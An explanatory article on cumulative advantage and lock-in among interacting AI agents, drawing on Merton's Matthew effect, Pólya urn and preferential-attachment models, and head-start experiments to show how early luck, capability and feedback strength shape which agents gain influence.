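# Cumulative advantage and influence concentration among interacting AI agents

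## What cumulative advantage means for AI agents

Cumulative advantage is a process in which having more of something now raises the chance of getting more of it later. Sociologists developed the idea to explain why a few scientists get so much of the credit, and later applied it to schooling and to careers in general. The same process can arise among AI agents, which are programs that act and respond to other such programs. Today an agent is usually a language model (software trained on a large body of text to produce text) with instructions, a memory and some tools. Developers link agents so that one plans a piece of software and others write the parts, or so that agents trade with each other on behalf of customers. Agents also post and vote on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

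Interacting AI agents must repeatedly choose which other agents to deal with, and some end up with more influence than others. An agent's influence is the share of other agents' choices, attention, work or beliefs that traces back to it. Other agents can give it influence in four ways. They can copy its answers or its way of doing a task. They can consult it before deciding. They can hire it, which means handing over a piece of work, sometimes for payment. And they can rank it highly, through upvotes, ratings or a place on a leaderboard.

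Past success can influence the next choice in each of these channels. An agent looking for advice may have a record of whom it asked before. An agent that is hiring may see how many jobs each candidate has completed. A ranked list shows the leader first, so more readers see it and vote for it. When agents copy one another and five have given the same answer, the sixth sees that answer five times. These effects can favor the leading agent even if it isn't good. A designer can prevent them, for example by hiding the job counts and shuffling the list.

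### Where the idea comes from

The sociologist Robert K. Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, published in 1968, drew on interviews that Harriet Zuckerman had held with Nobel laureates. The laureates kept returning to one complaint, or confession: famous scientists get too much credit for a piece of work and unknown ones too little. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more. (Twenty years later Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, wrote that Zuckerman should have been a co-author of the original paper, which is a fair illustration of its thesis.)

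Showing that fame itself brings credit requires comparing people whose work is equally good. Merton looked at two situations that come close to this, coauthored papers and discoveries that several people made independently. The 1988 essay adds the case of the geneticists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby, who wrote two papers as equal partners and published them back to back, each taking first authorship once. Lewontin was better known to the journal's readers. The paper with his name first collected about 525 citations, and the other about 310. The difference suggests that fame brought credit but doesn't prove it, because one paper described a method and the other the results, and readers may have had more use for results.

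Merton's explanation starts from the fact that scientists can't read everything, so they look for cues about what deserves their time, such as the author's reputation. He cites a survey in which the author's identity accounted for 15 to 23 percent of psychologists' behaviour in selecting articles. Readers who expect a paper to matter also read it with more care and get more out of it, which helps to confirm their expectation. Agents that face a hundred candidates and can check only a few are in much the same position.

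Merton saw some good in the effect. It is unfair to unknown scientists, but a good result may spread faster under a well-known name. The effect harms knowledge when people judge work by its author's name instead of its merits. Merton's example is a manuscript by Lord Rayleigh that reached a committee of the British Association without his name on it. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

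Near its end, the 1968 paper uses the phrase "cumulative advantage" to describe how rich institutions get richer "at a rate that makes the poor become relatively poorer". Centres with a record of excellence receive more money, and their prestige draws the most promising students. Six American universities had produced 22 percent of the doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 percent of the doctorates who later won Nobel prizes. *Cumulative advantage* (2021), a handbook chapter, stresses that the process concerns how paths diverge within a group, not the path of any single member. An agent whose count of consultations doubles has gained no advantage if every other agent's count doubled too.

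Derek de Solla Price formalized the idea in 1976 in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*. In his model, members of a population gain new successes in proportion to the successes they already have, and a lack of success brings no penalty. This produces a very lopsided distribution, where most members have one or two successes and a handful have enormous numbers.

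### Three reasons for a lead

The figures for the six universities fit cumulative advantage, but they also fit the possibility that those universities picked the best students and would have produced the most laureates on any budget. Similarly, any leading agent's position could come from cumulative advantage or from having been better to begin with.

Suppose agent A receives 40 of the 100 consultations in a system of ten agents. A may be more capable, so agents who consult it get better answers and come back. It may have come first and built up a record while there was nobody else to ask. Or the first few agents to need advice may have picked A at random from equal candidates, and later ones followed its record. In practice, these reasons mix. Merton allowed that cumulative advantage can start from ability or from chance, and the extra opportunities it brings are real in either case.

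You can't tell these stories apart from a snapshot of the shares, since each can end with A at 40. A high rank is weak evidence of skill in any case. *Imitation versus serendipity in ranking dynamics* (2024) points to considerable evidence that imitating top performers can backfire and leave skill only weakly associated with measured performance.

Comparing age groups in a single snapshot can mislead about how inequality changes over time. Merton reports that Paul Allison and John Stewart made this comparison among about two thousand American scientists and found more inequality among the older ones, in both publications and citations. A later study that followed cohorts of chemists and biochemists found that inequality in publications grew as they aged, but inequality in citation rates did not.

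Following the same members over time is better, but it helps less than one would expect. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025), in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, proved that records alone cannot settle the matter, however long they are. For example, suppose we have a large number of agents and record, for each task, whether a given agent got it.

In one world, all agents are identical and only an agent's past results affect its chance of getting a task. Each agent starts with a chance of 1/2, and after getting *k* of *n* tasks, its chance of getting the next one is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). In the other world, past results have no effect. Each agent has a fixed talent *p*, which is its chance of getting any task, and *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the agents.

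Now work out how often an agent gets its first two tasks. In the world of pure feedback this is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. In the world of pure talent it is the average of *p*² over all agents, which is also 1/3. Three in a row comes to 1/4 in both. Every possible sequence of successes and failures has the same probability in the two worlds, so no statistical test on the sequences can say which world produced them. (The feedback world is the simplest of the urn models, which the next section takes up.)

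The general theorem is that any record of repeated outcomes could have been generated by feedback alone or by differences in talent alone.

A fixed-talent model is often the simpler one, but simplicity is not a good reason to prefer it, because the simple version fails on real data. If talent and conditions stay constant, the order of an agent's results carries no information. Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested this on scientists' citations and on survey answers about people's attitudes, and order mattered in both. It also mattered in song downloads by people who could not see what anyone else had downloaded, where feedback was impossible by design. These results do not count against talent as a cause.

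### Concentration and entrenchment

Dominance can mean either concentration or entrenchment. Concentration is how unequally the agents share influence at one moment. Entrenchment is when the same agents keep a large share over time, even when better agents are available. Influence can be highly concentrated without any entrenchment.

The table gives invented counts of the consultations each of ten agents received in January and in June. Each month totals 100 consultations, and the table includes two versions of June.

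| Agent | January | June, same leaders | June, new leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| E | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| F | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| G | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| H | 3 | 4 | 40 |
| I | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| J | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| **Gini coefficient** | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.516 |
| **Top-10% share** | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| **January's top three still in the top three** | – | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

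The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when all shares are equal, to 1, when one member has everything. It is the average gap between agents' counts, taken over every pairing, including each agent with itself, divided by twice the mean count. Here the average gap is 10.32 and twice the mean count is 20, so the coefficient is 0.516.

The top-10% share, a simpler measure, is the part of the total that goes to the highest-scoring tenth of the agents, which in a group of ten is one agent. Neither measure depends on which agent has which score, so both are the same in all three columns. Turnover does, because it is the fraction of leaders who have lost their place by a later date. It is zero in one version of June and 100% in the other.

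Both measures of concentration need some care when groups are small or padded with inactive members. With ten agents, the Gini coefficient cannot exceed 0.9, even if one agent receives every consultation. The coefficient also depends on who counts as a member. Adding ten agents that nobody consults to the January column raises it from 0.516 to 0.758, although the consultations themselves haven't changed. The top-10% share rises to 60 percent because the top tenth is now two agents. A platform with many silent accounts will look very unequal for this reason alone.

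Running totals can hide turnover. In the version of June with new leaders, A received 5 consultations and H received 40, but when January is added, A still comes first with 45 against 43 for H. A leaderboard of lifetime totals would keep A on top for a while after nearly every agent had stopped consulting it. Merton described a similar ratchet among scientists, in which a Nobel laureate remains a laureate for life. Lifetime totals also favour early arrivals even without feedback, because older agents have had more time to accumulate consultations. Anyone looking for entrenchment should therefore count the consultations each agent receives in each period. But if other agents can see the lifetime totals and use them to choose whom to consult, the totals create feedback.

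The distinction also matters for the remedies. Merton wrote in 1988 that the gaps between the haves and the have-nots widen "until dampened by countervailing processes", and asked why Harvard, Columbia and Rockefeller had a third of the American laureates rather than nearly all of them. He offered admittedly speculative answers. Talented young people may not want to stay where their mentors overshadow them. A poorer university can concentrate its money in one department and compete successfully there, and governments may deliberately spread funds more widely.

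The designer of a system of agents can add dampers, which are rules meant to weaken the link between past and future influence. A damper might give older successes less weight, make some choices at random, or cap what one agent may receive.

A damper can reduce concentration without changing the ranking. Suppose a cap limits every agent to 20 consultations a month, and the 20 that A loses in January are split equally among the five least consulted agents. The Gini coefficient drops from 0.516 to 0.25, but A, B and C are still the top three. A rule that replaced the leaders every month would instead produce full turnover and leave inequality as high as before.

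### What would count as evidence of entrenchment

Even if A, B and C stay on top in June, that does not establish entrenchment. They may be the best three agents in the system, in which case the others are right to keep consulting them. Establishing entrenchment requires evidence that A, B and C would stay on top even if other agents were better.

Parallel runs can help show whether an agent leads because of its capability or because of when it arrived. An operator runs the same system many times independently, with the same agents arriving in the same order. If different agents win in different runs, neither capability nor arrival order can explain the difference, since both were fixed. If one agent wins every time, the operator can repeat the runs with the arrival order shuffled. If the same agent still wins, that suggests capability is the cause, whereas wins by whichever agent arrives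 first suggest timing.

Some runs should also hide past choices, to show how much inequality there would be without feedback. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), used this design with 14,341 people who could download unfamiliar songs. Eight groups saw the download counts of earlier participants in their own group, and a ninth saw none. Stronger social influence made success more unequal and harder to predict. Parallel runs are easier with AI agents than with people, because an operator can restart a group of agents from the same state.

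Another test is to give randomly chosen agents a head start, such as a few unearned upvotes or jobs, and later compare them with agents that got none. Because the choice is random, any lasting difference comes from the head start. Gelastopoulos and colleagues describe experiments of this kind with people in four settings, where arbitrary early successes multiplied the later rate of success by a factor that stayed mostly stable. They also cite a European grant competition in which applicants who had just cleared the funding threshold went on to win money at roughly twice the rate of those who had just missed it. Those grants weren't awarded at random, but applicants so close to the threshold should be nearly equal in merit. The most telling test of entrenchment would be to give the head start to an agent known to be weaker and check whether better agents catch up.

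The remaining option, and often the only one open to an outsider, is to follow the leaders of one system over time. Low turnover among them is a reason to suspect cumulative advantage, but it doesn't prove it. The case is stronger if someone has measured the agents' capability on tasks outside the system and a more capable agent arrives late but fails to gain influence. The outside measurement is needed because a system that overlooks an agent leaves no record of what that agent could have done. Merton made the same point about late bloomers in schools, since we know only of those who eventually bloomed.

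## When early or more capable agents win: the models

The simplest model of cumulative advantage is the Pólya urn, which Pólya and Eggenberger introduced. An urn holds balls of several colours. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it along with another ball of the same colour. For AI agents, each colour can stand for an agent and each ball for one consultation that agent has received. An agent's chance of getting the next consultation then equals its share of all consultations so far. Every agent has to start with at least one ball, because an agent with none would never be consulted.

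### Identical agents

Suppose agents A and B are equally good, and A has received three consultations to B's one. A gets the next consultation with probability 3/4, which raises its share to 4/5. B gets it with probability 1/4, which lowers A's share to 3/5. A's expected share after this consultation is therefore still 3/4. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so A's expected final share is also 3/4.

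The actual final share can be very different. Each new consultation is a smaller part of the total than the one before, so the shares gradually settle, but at random values. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) states that the final shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over ways of dividing a whole, whose parameters are the starting counts. If A and B start with one consultation each, every final split is equally likely, so 90 to 10 is as likely as 50 to 50. If A starts with three and B with one, the probability that A ends below a share *x* is *x*³. A therefore has a (1/2)³, or 12.5%, chance of losing its majority and an 87.5% chance of keeping it.

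Chance affects the final shares most in the early consultations. At 3 to 1, A's expected final share is 75%, with a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. At 30 to 10 the expected share is still 75%, but the standard deviation is only 7 points, and at 300 to 100 it is 2. The agents' shares after a few hundred consultations depend mostly on the first few dozen.

If ten identical agents start with one consultation each, the luckiest ends up with 29% of all consultations on average, which is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10)/10. The runner-up gets about 19% and the unluckiest agent 1%. Without feedback, all ten would approach 10%. Someone who saw only one run could easily mistake the top agent for the best one.

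### Stronger and weaker feedback

Agents may give past consultations less or more weight than in the Pólya urn model. This weight is set by the reinforcement exponent *b*. An agent with *k* past consultations is consulted next with a probability proportional to *k*ᵇ. Suppose agent A has four past consultations and agent B has one. A's chance of being consulted next is 50% at *b* = 0, where past consultations have no effect, 67% at *b* = 0.5, 80% at *b* = 1, which is the Pólya urn, and 94% at *b* = 2.

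For a fixed set of identical agents, the long-run shares of choices depend on whether *b* is below, at or above 1. If *b* is below 1, the shares even out, whatever the starting counts. If *b* equals 1, they settle at random values. If *b* is above 1, one agent eventually receives every new choice.

To see why the change comes at exactly *b* = 1, suppose each agent has an alarm clock and gets a consultation whenever it rings. After *k* consultations, the wait until the next ring is random and averages 1/*k*ᵇ. If the waits are exponentially distributed, the order in which the clocks ring has the same probabilities as the urn. One agent's average waits add up to 1 + 1/2ᵇ + 1/3ᵇ and so on. If *b* is 1 or less, this sum grows without limit, so no agent can collect infinitely many consultations in a finite time, and all of them keep collecting. If *b* is above 1, the sum is finite (about 1.64 at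 *b* = 2), so each clock would ring infinitely often within a finite time. One clock gets there first, and its infinitely many rings come before any the other clocks would have made later, so the other agents never get another consultation.

When *b* is above 1, a small lead matters more than in the Pólya urn, where *b* = 1. If two identical agents have 610 and 590 consultations, the leader has about a 72% chance of ending with the majority at *b* = 1 and about an 84% chance of ending with a monopoly at *b* = 2. How long the other agent keeps being consulted varies enormously between runs, so a system may be heading for a monopoly well before anyone can see it.

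When *b* is below 1, shares can take extremely long to even out. For *b* between 1/2 and 1, the gap between an agent's share and an equal share shrinks in proportion to *n* to the power *b* − 1, where *n* is the number of choices so far. At *b* = 0.8, halving the gap takes 32 times as many choices, so a system that has made 1,000 would have to reach about 32,000. A team of agents that disbands after an afternoon may never make that many.

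When *b* is below 1, one agent can also become entrenched in first place without influence becoming concentrated. Among identical agents, the lead changes hands only finitely often if *b* is above 1/2, but keeps changing hands forever if *b* is 1/2 or less. At *b* = 0.8, one agent eventually takes the lead for good, yet all shares approach equality because its lead in consultations grows more slowly than the total. A measure of turnover in first place would show this complete entrenchment, which a measure of inequality would almost entirely miss.

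Small departures from the *b* = 1 rule change the long-run outcome. If the chance of a consultation is proportional to *k* times the logarithm of *k*, which grows only slightly faster than *k*, one agent's share tends to 100%, while if it is proportional to *k* divided by that logarithm, the shares even out. In the *k* log *k* case, the other agents never stop receiving occasional consultations. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), a paper on a broader family of urns, likewise distinguishes between an agent whose share tends to 100% and one that receives every choice after some point. The exact results for *b* = 1 are a useful reference point, but *b* is unlikely to equal exactly 1 in any real group of agents.

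*The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* also stresses that not every kind of imitation leads to lock-in. In one of its examples, each new agent choosing between two options looks at three earlier choices at random, follows the majority of the three with probability *p*, and otherwise picks the other option. If *p* is 80%, the group returns to an even split from any start. If *p* is 90%, one option ends with about 85% of the choices, and early chance decides which. Lock-in occurs only when *p* is above 5/6, or about 83%. Agents just below that threshold still copy each other most of the time, so an observer who knew only that agents usually copy each other could not predict whether a group would lock in.

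### Networks that keep growing

The urns above have a fixed set of agents, but new agents keep joining an open platform. Models of growing networks cover this case. In these models, each new node links to one or more existing nodes. In Barabási and Albert's model, introduced in *Emergence of scaling in random networks* (1999), a node's chance of attracting a new link is proportional to the number of links it already has. This rule is preferential attachment with an exponent of 1.

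Early nodes tend to get more links in this model. A node's number of links grows on average as the square root of *t*/*t*₀, where *t* is the current step and *t*₀ is the step at which the node arrived. If each newcomer makes one link, then after 10,000 steps the first node has about 100 links and a node from step 100 has about 10. That 10 to 1 ratio stays the same however long the network grows. But the first node holds only about 1% of all links at that point, and by step one million it will hold about 0.1%. The oldest nodes keep their rank, but their shares shrink because newcomers' links go to more and more nodes.

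Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz (2000), in *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, worked out what happens at other exponents. When a network grows from a thousand nodes to a million, the number of links to the most-connected node grows about 4-fold if the exponent is 0.5 and about 32-fold if it is 1. Above 1, it grows about 1,000-fold, as fast as the network itself, because a single node receives nearly every link. Above 2, there is a chance that every new node links to the first one. At an exponent of 3, that chance is 27%.

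The three regimes carry over from the urns, except that growing networks don't even out completely when the exponent is below 1, since older nodes have had longer to collect links. The rule about who leads also carries over. Banerjee and Bhamidi (2020), in *Persistence of hubs in growing random networks*, proved under fairly general conditions that one node eventually becomes the top hub permanently if the exponent is above 1/2. At 1/2 or below, any two nodes tie again and again, so no node stays on top. They also found that with an exponent between 1/2 and 1, the top hub can keep changing if new nodes occasionally arrive with very many links of their own. This exception may matter for open platforms, where an agent that brings a large following from elsewhere might be such a node.

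One usually cannot infer the exponent from the final distribution of links. Krapivsky and colleagues compared their formulas with the citation record of 783,339 papers, the most cited of which had 8,904 citations. An exponent of about 0.86 fits that maximum, but so does a rule that is proportional for well-cited papers and slightly different for the rest. For exponents between about 0.8 and 1, the predicted distributions are nearly the same for nodes with up to 1,000 links. The outcome is also unusually sensitive to detail when the exponent is 1. According to *Organization of Growing Random Networks*, changing only the chance that a node with one link gets a second can substantially change how unequal the whole network becomes. To measure the exponent, one has to record which node received each new link and how many links it had at the time, as researchers have since done for teams of AI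 agents.

### Lock-in without blind copying

In the urn models, agents follow the record for no stated reason. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed that well-informed choosers can produce the same result if an option gets better as more people use it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models adopters who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each adopter picks whichever technology is better for them at that moment and keeps it.

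Suppose an A-lover gets a benefit of 10 from technology A and 8 from technology B, a B-lover gets the reverse, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its benefit. At first everyone follows their own taste, so each choice moves the gap in adopters up or down by one, like a coin toss. But if B gets more than 20 adopters ahead, its extra benefit exceeds 2, so A-lovers choose B as well and A never gets another adopter. With these numbers, one technology locks in after 441 choices on average, and each is equally likely to win.

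Arthur drew four conclusions about choice under such increasing returns. The outcome may be inefficient, because the losing technology might have become the better one if people had adopted it. It is also inflexible, and unpredictable even for someone who knows everybody's preferences. Finally, it is path dependent, because small early events decide it instead of averaging out. None of the four applies when returns diminish with use, as with hydroelectric power when the best dam sites run out.

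The inflexibility makes a lock-in hard to correct later. A small subsidy to the excluded technology has no effect because the gap it has to close keeps widening, while a subsidy large enough to work may drive out the current leader instead. Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) adds that lock-in can get worse when adopters form expectations about what others will choose.

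The result may not hold if the benefits of further use level off, because both technologies can then survive. A coding agent that learns from each job may improve a lot over its first hundred jobs and hardly at all over the next thousand. Its lead in quality then stops growing, and a rival can catch up after a hundred jobs, though getting those jobs is difficult.

### When some agents are better

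So far, all agents have been equally good, or good for different users. In this section they differ in attractiveness, *a*, and an agent's chance of getting the next consultation is proportional to *a* × *k*ᵇ. Attractiveness is how likely an agent is to be chosen over others with equal past success. It may reflect capability, but if the choosers like confident answers, it may just reflect confidence. The models represent both with the same *a*, so "the better agent wins" below means only that the more attractive agent wins.

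Below *b* = 1, attractiveness alone determines the final shares. Once shares have settled, each agent gets new consultations in proportion to its share *s*, so *s* is proportional to *a* × *s*ᵇ. Solving for *s* shows that it is proportional to *a* to the power 1/(1 − *b*). An agent that is twice as attractive as its rival ends up ahead 2 to 1 at *b* = 0, 4 to 1 at *b* = 0.5 and 32 to 1 at *b* = 0.8. The formula does not include the starting counts, so any head start fades.

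Extreme inequality is therefore possible without luck or entrenchment. At *b* = 0.8, an agent twice as attractive as its rival ends up with 97% of the consultations, a lead of 32 to 1, whichever agent came first. Even a 10% edge becomes a lead of 1.6 to 1. If a third agent arrived that was twice as attractive as the leader, it would eventually lead that agent by 32 to 1 as well. Whether 97% is a fair share for an agent twice as attractive is a separate question.

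A platform's designer may have some control over the exponent. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015) analyses markets in which consumers try a product before deciding whether to buy it, and the popularity signal is the product's market share raised to a power *r*. If *r* is between 0 and 1 and the display order is fixed, for example by quality, the market reaches a single equilibrium in which shares depend only on quality. If *r* is above 1, the market becomes unpredictable and in many cases ends in a monopoly, with the winner depending on the starting conditions. A platform that shows agents the square root of each candidate's job count, instead of the count itself, might therefore reduce the effect of early leads, but only if the agents respond to the number as the model assumes.

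At *b* = 1, the most attractive agent's share tends to 100%, but it can take extremely long to get there. The agents' counts grow exponentially at rates proportional to their attractiveness, so if B is 10% less attractive than A and both start level, B's count is roughly A's count to the power 0.9. When A has received 10,000 consultations, B has received about 3,981, or 28% of the total. B's share falls to 20% when A's count reaches a million, and to 11% when it reaches a billion. In a system of any realistic size, small differences in attractiveness at *b* = 1 do not produce a monopoly, and early luck can easily outweigh them.

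*A note on Pólya urns* (2025) studies a similar case, in which a draw adds more balls for some colours than for others. The weaker colour can lead for a while through early luck, but an eventual winner that starts in the lead has a positive chance of staying there throughout. An agent that has never lost first place may therefore have held it on merit the whole time.

How long does it take a better agent to overcome a large head start? Suppose A has 1,000 consultations, and B has one but is twice as attractive. The growth curves behind Gottfried and Grosskinsky's results give the point at which B catches up, leaving random fluctuations aside:

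| Reinforcement exponent | Consultations each agent has when B catches up |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 2,000 |
| 0.5 | about 3,900 |
| 0.8 | about 16,000 |
| 1 | about 1,000,000 |
| 1.5 | B doesn't catch up |

In theory, the head start fades at every exponent *b* up to 1, but the fading becomes slow well before *b* reaches 1. Someone watching the first 10,000 consultations at *b* = 0.8 will see the weaker agent ahead throughout and may conclude that its lead is locked in.

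When *b* is above 1, a weaker agent can permanently shut out a better one. Suppose *b* = 2, both agents start with one consultation, and B is twice as attractive as A. A has a 1/3 chance of getting the next consultation. If it does, its weight becomes 1 × 2² = 4 against B's 2 × 1² = 2, so one chance consultation is enough to make A the favourite by two to one.

When both agents already have large counts, luck matters less and the winner is nearly certain. Gottfried and Grosskinsky's condition implies that an agent half as attractive as its rival wins if the ratio of its count to its rival's exceeds 2 to the power 1/(*b* − 1). This threshold is 1,024 to 1 at *b* = 1.1, 4 to 1 at *b* = 1.5, and 2 to 1 at *b* = 2, so the danger of locking in the worse agent grows with the exponent. An exponent slightly above 1 still produces a monopoly, but usually the better agent's, unless the weaker one had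 almost no competition for a long time.

A latecomer has poor prospects when *b* is above 1. If *b* = 2 and a newcomer with one consultation faces an incumbent with 100, the newcomer has only about a 2% chance of ever being consulted again, even if it is twice as attractive. It would most likely fail without anyone finding out how good it was.

### Newcomers who are better

Barabási and Albert's network model doesn't let a more capable latecomer overtake, since the older of two nodes stays ahead on average. Bianconi and Barabási changed this in *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks* by giving each node a fitness, their term for attractiveness. A node's chance of attracting a new link is proportional to its fitness times its number of links. The reinforcement exponent is still 1, but fitter nodes gain links faster.

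In this model a node's links grow in proportion to *t*/*t*₀ raised to a power that depends on its fitness. All nodes compete for the same new links, and their total weight (the sum of each node's fitness times its links) grows in proportion to *t*. A node with fitness *η* and *k* links therefore gains links at a rate of *ηk*/(*Ct*), where *C* is a constant that depends on how fitness varies among all nodes. Solving for *k* gives an exponent of *η*/*C*. If fitness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, *C* is 1.255, and the fittest possible node has an exponent of about 0.8. If all nodes are equally fit, every node has an exponent of 1/2, as in the original model.

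A fitter latecomer always overtakes an older, less fit node, but this can take a very long time. Suppose one node arrives at step 1 with an exponent of 0.5, and another arrives at step 100 with an exponent of 0.7, which makes it 40% fitter. The newcomer catches up when (*t*/100)^0.7 = *t*^0.5, which gives *t* = 100^3.5, or 10 million. If it had arrived at step 10, it would have caught up at about step 3,200, and if it had arrived at step 1,000, at about step 32 billion. A smaller fitness advantage also lengthens the wait. With an exponent of 0.6 and arrival at step 100, the newcomer catches up at step one trillion.

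Whether this counts as entrenchment depends on how long the network lasts. If the network grows indefinitely, the fitter agent eventually overtakes the earlier one. But on a platform that closes after a million agents have joined, the newcomer from step 100 never catches up, even though it is 40% fitter and joined when the network was 0.01% of its final size.

How much latecomers can gain also depends on how common high fitness is. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) analysed the fitness model rigorously in *First to Market is not Everything* and found three phases. If all nodes are equally fit, the first movers keep their advantage. If fitness varies and nodes near the maximum fitness are fairly common, fitter nodes grow faster, but each node's share of the network still shrinks. If nodes near the maximum are very rare, a constant fraction of all links keeps moving to ever fitter newcomers.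 Borgs and colleagues call this the innovation-pays-off phase.

For example, let fitness range from 0 to 1. If one newcomer in ten exceeds 0.9, as with an even spread, the network isn't in the innovation-pays-off phase. But if only one in a thousand exceeds 0.9, and only one in a million exceeds 0.99, then at any moment at least half of the links in the network's long-run future will go to nodes fitter than any that has arrived so far. Rarity helps because an exceptional newcomer meets weak competition, so its links grow almost as fast as the network. Bianconi and Barabási, in *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks*, had already predicted such phases from an analogy with the physics of gases, and used the label "winner-takes-all". In the analysis of Borgs and colleagues, influence is concentrated among the fittest nodes but keeps passing to fitter newcomers, rather than staying with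 one winner as the label suggests. They left open how quickly the fitter newcomers take over.

### Predictions and assumptions

The table summarises the predictions for each range of the exponent. Capability affects the outcome only through an agent's attractiveness, so the third column applies to capable agents only where choosers can recognise capability.

| Reinforcement exponent | Does being early matter? | Does being more attractive matter? | Can a latecomer win? |
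|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | For a while, and for a long while if *b* is near 1 | Yes, it sets the final shares, and feedback magnifies it | Yes, if it is more attractive |
| Exactly 1 | Permanently among equals, otherwise for very long | Yes, the most attractive agent wins in the end | Yes, if it is more attractive, but often only after a huge number of choices |
| Above 1 | Yes, often decisively | Yes, while no agent is far ahead | Rarely, once one agent is far ahead |

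These predictions assume that attractiveness, or fitness, never changes. *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018) calls constant fitness the core assumption of the Bianconi-Barabási model, and Bianconi and Barabási note that it can fail, as when an actor stops acting. For AI agents, it fails whenever a developer replaces the underlying language model, which can suddenly turn a weak agent into a strong one while its record stays the same. It also fails if agents learn from their work, because each job then makes an agent more attractive as well as better known. The total feedback is then stronger than the effect of the record alone.

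The models also omit forgetting and deliberate exploration of overlooked agents, either of which would change the results. Without forgetting, a consultation from the first day counts as much as one from yesterday. All choosers see the same complete record, while real agents may know only the few others they have dealt with.

Finally, these models put no limit on how many requests an agent can serve. When *b* is above 1, the winner has to serve every request, which no human expert could do. This assumption may be more accurate for AI agents than for the scientists and companies that the models first described, because an operator can often run thousands of copies of a popular agent at once. Where computing power is scarce, requests to the winner will queue, and some will go to the runner-up instead.

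## Following the crowd: experiments with people and with language models

The urn and network models do not determine the reinforcement exponent, which describes how strongly choosers respond to past popularity. It has to be measured by experiment, and most experiments so far have been on people. In 2026 researchers repeated the best known of them with language models.

### Music Lab

In the song-download experiment described earlier, known as Music Lab, Salganik and colleagues recruited visitors, mostly from a website for teenagers, and showed them 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it. The group that saw no download counts was the independent world, and the eight groups that saw counts were the influence worlds. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

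The experiment measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent world. Quality here means the song's appeal to these visitors, not critics' judgment of it, so it corresponds to attractiveness in the urn models.

In the first of two runs of the experiment, the site displayed the songs in a grid and shuffled their positions for each visitor. In the second, it listed them in one column with the most downloaded song at the top. The ranked list influenced visitors more strongly, making success more unequal and less predictable. But even with the shuffled grid, success was more unequal in every influence world than in the independent world. The best songs seldom flopped and the worst seldom became hits, but a song in between could end up almost anywhere in the rankings.

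The order of the list may matter more than the counts. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), which repeats the design with images, cites a study by Hogg and Lerman in which an item's position had twice the effect of social influence. It also cites a Music Lab experiment by another team that found no evidence of social influence. The strength of the feedback seems to depend a good deal on the setting, so a figure from Music Lab may not hold for a marketplace of agents.

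Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalyzed the Music Lab data by splitting each visitor's decision into two steps, sampling a song and then downloading it. Popularity influenced which songs visitors sampled, but once they had heard a song, they relied on their own judgment to decide whether to download it. If agents hired this way, they would use popularity to choose whom to try out, then hire based on the results of the trial.

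### Head starts outside the laboratory

In a study published in 2014, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues measured the effect of a single early success, which Music Lab does not isolate. They handed out successes at random on four real websites. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes the results.

On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, researchers donated to 100 of 200 new, unfunded projects. Of the projects they funded, 70% later attracted at least one other donor, compared with 39% of the rest. The funded projects received an average of 2.49 later donations, and the others received 1.11. On the review site Epinions, the researchers picked 305 new reviews that they considered very helpful and rated a random subset of them "very helpful". Two weeks later, the reviews they had rated had an average of 14.9 positive ratings from other users, and the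 rest had 11.4. Wikipedia editors who got an award from the researchers went on to receive more awards from fellow editors. On the petition site Change.org, adding a dozen signatures to a petition had a weaker long-term effect.

Larger gifts did not help in proportion to their size. In a second Kickstarter experiment, 32% of projects without a gift attracted a donor, compared with 74% of those with one gift and 87% of those with four. The difference between one gift and four was not statistically significant. If the projects were otherwise alike and donors arrived at random, those percentages would mean that four gifts attracted donors about 1.5 times as fast as one gift. Under proportional feedback, they would have attracted donors four times as fast. Differences between projects hide some of the increase, but the result still suggests a reinforcement exponent below 1. The researchers doubted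 that cumulative advantage alone could produce extreme inequality. One of them, Soong Moon Kang, said in *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), a university press release, that help need not be large because the initial boost is what matters.

*Success breeds success in collective political behavior* repeated the petition experiment with head starts of several sizes. Larger head starts brought more signatures, but the effect was small.

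A head start may also change the person who gets it. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, an earlier experiment with Wikipedia awards, twelve editors who received an award won further ones from others, compared with two in the control group. But the award also raised median productivity by 60%, so it changed the editors' behavior as well as their reputation. An AI agent won't work harder because of an award unless its memory or instructions mention the award. Experiments on agents can therefore more easily separate an award's effect on reputation from its effect on the recipient's behavior.

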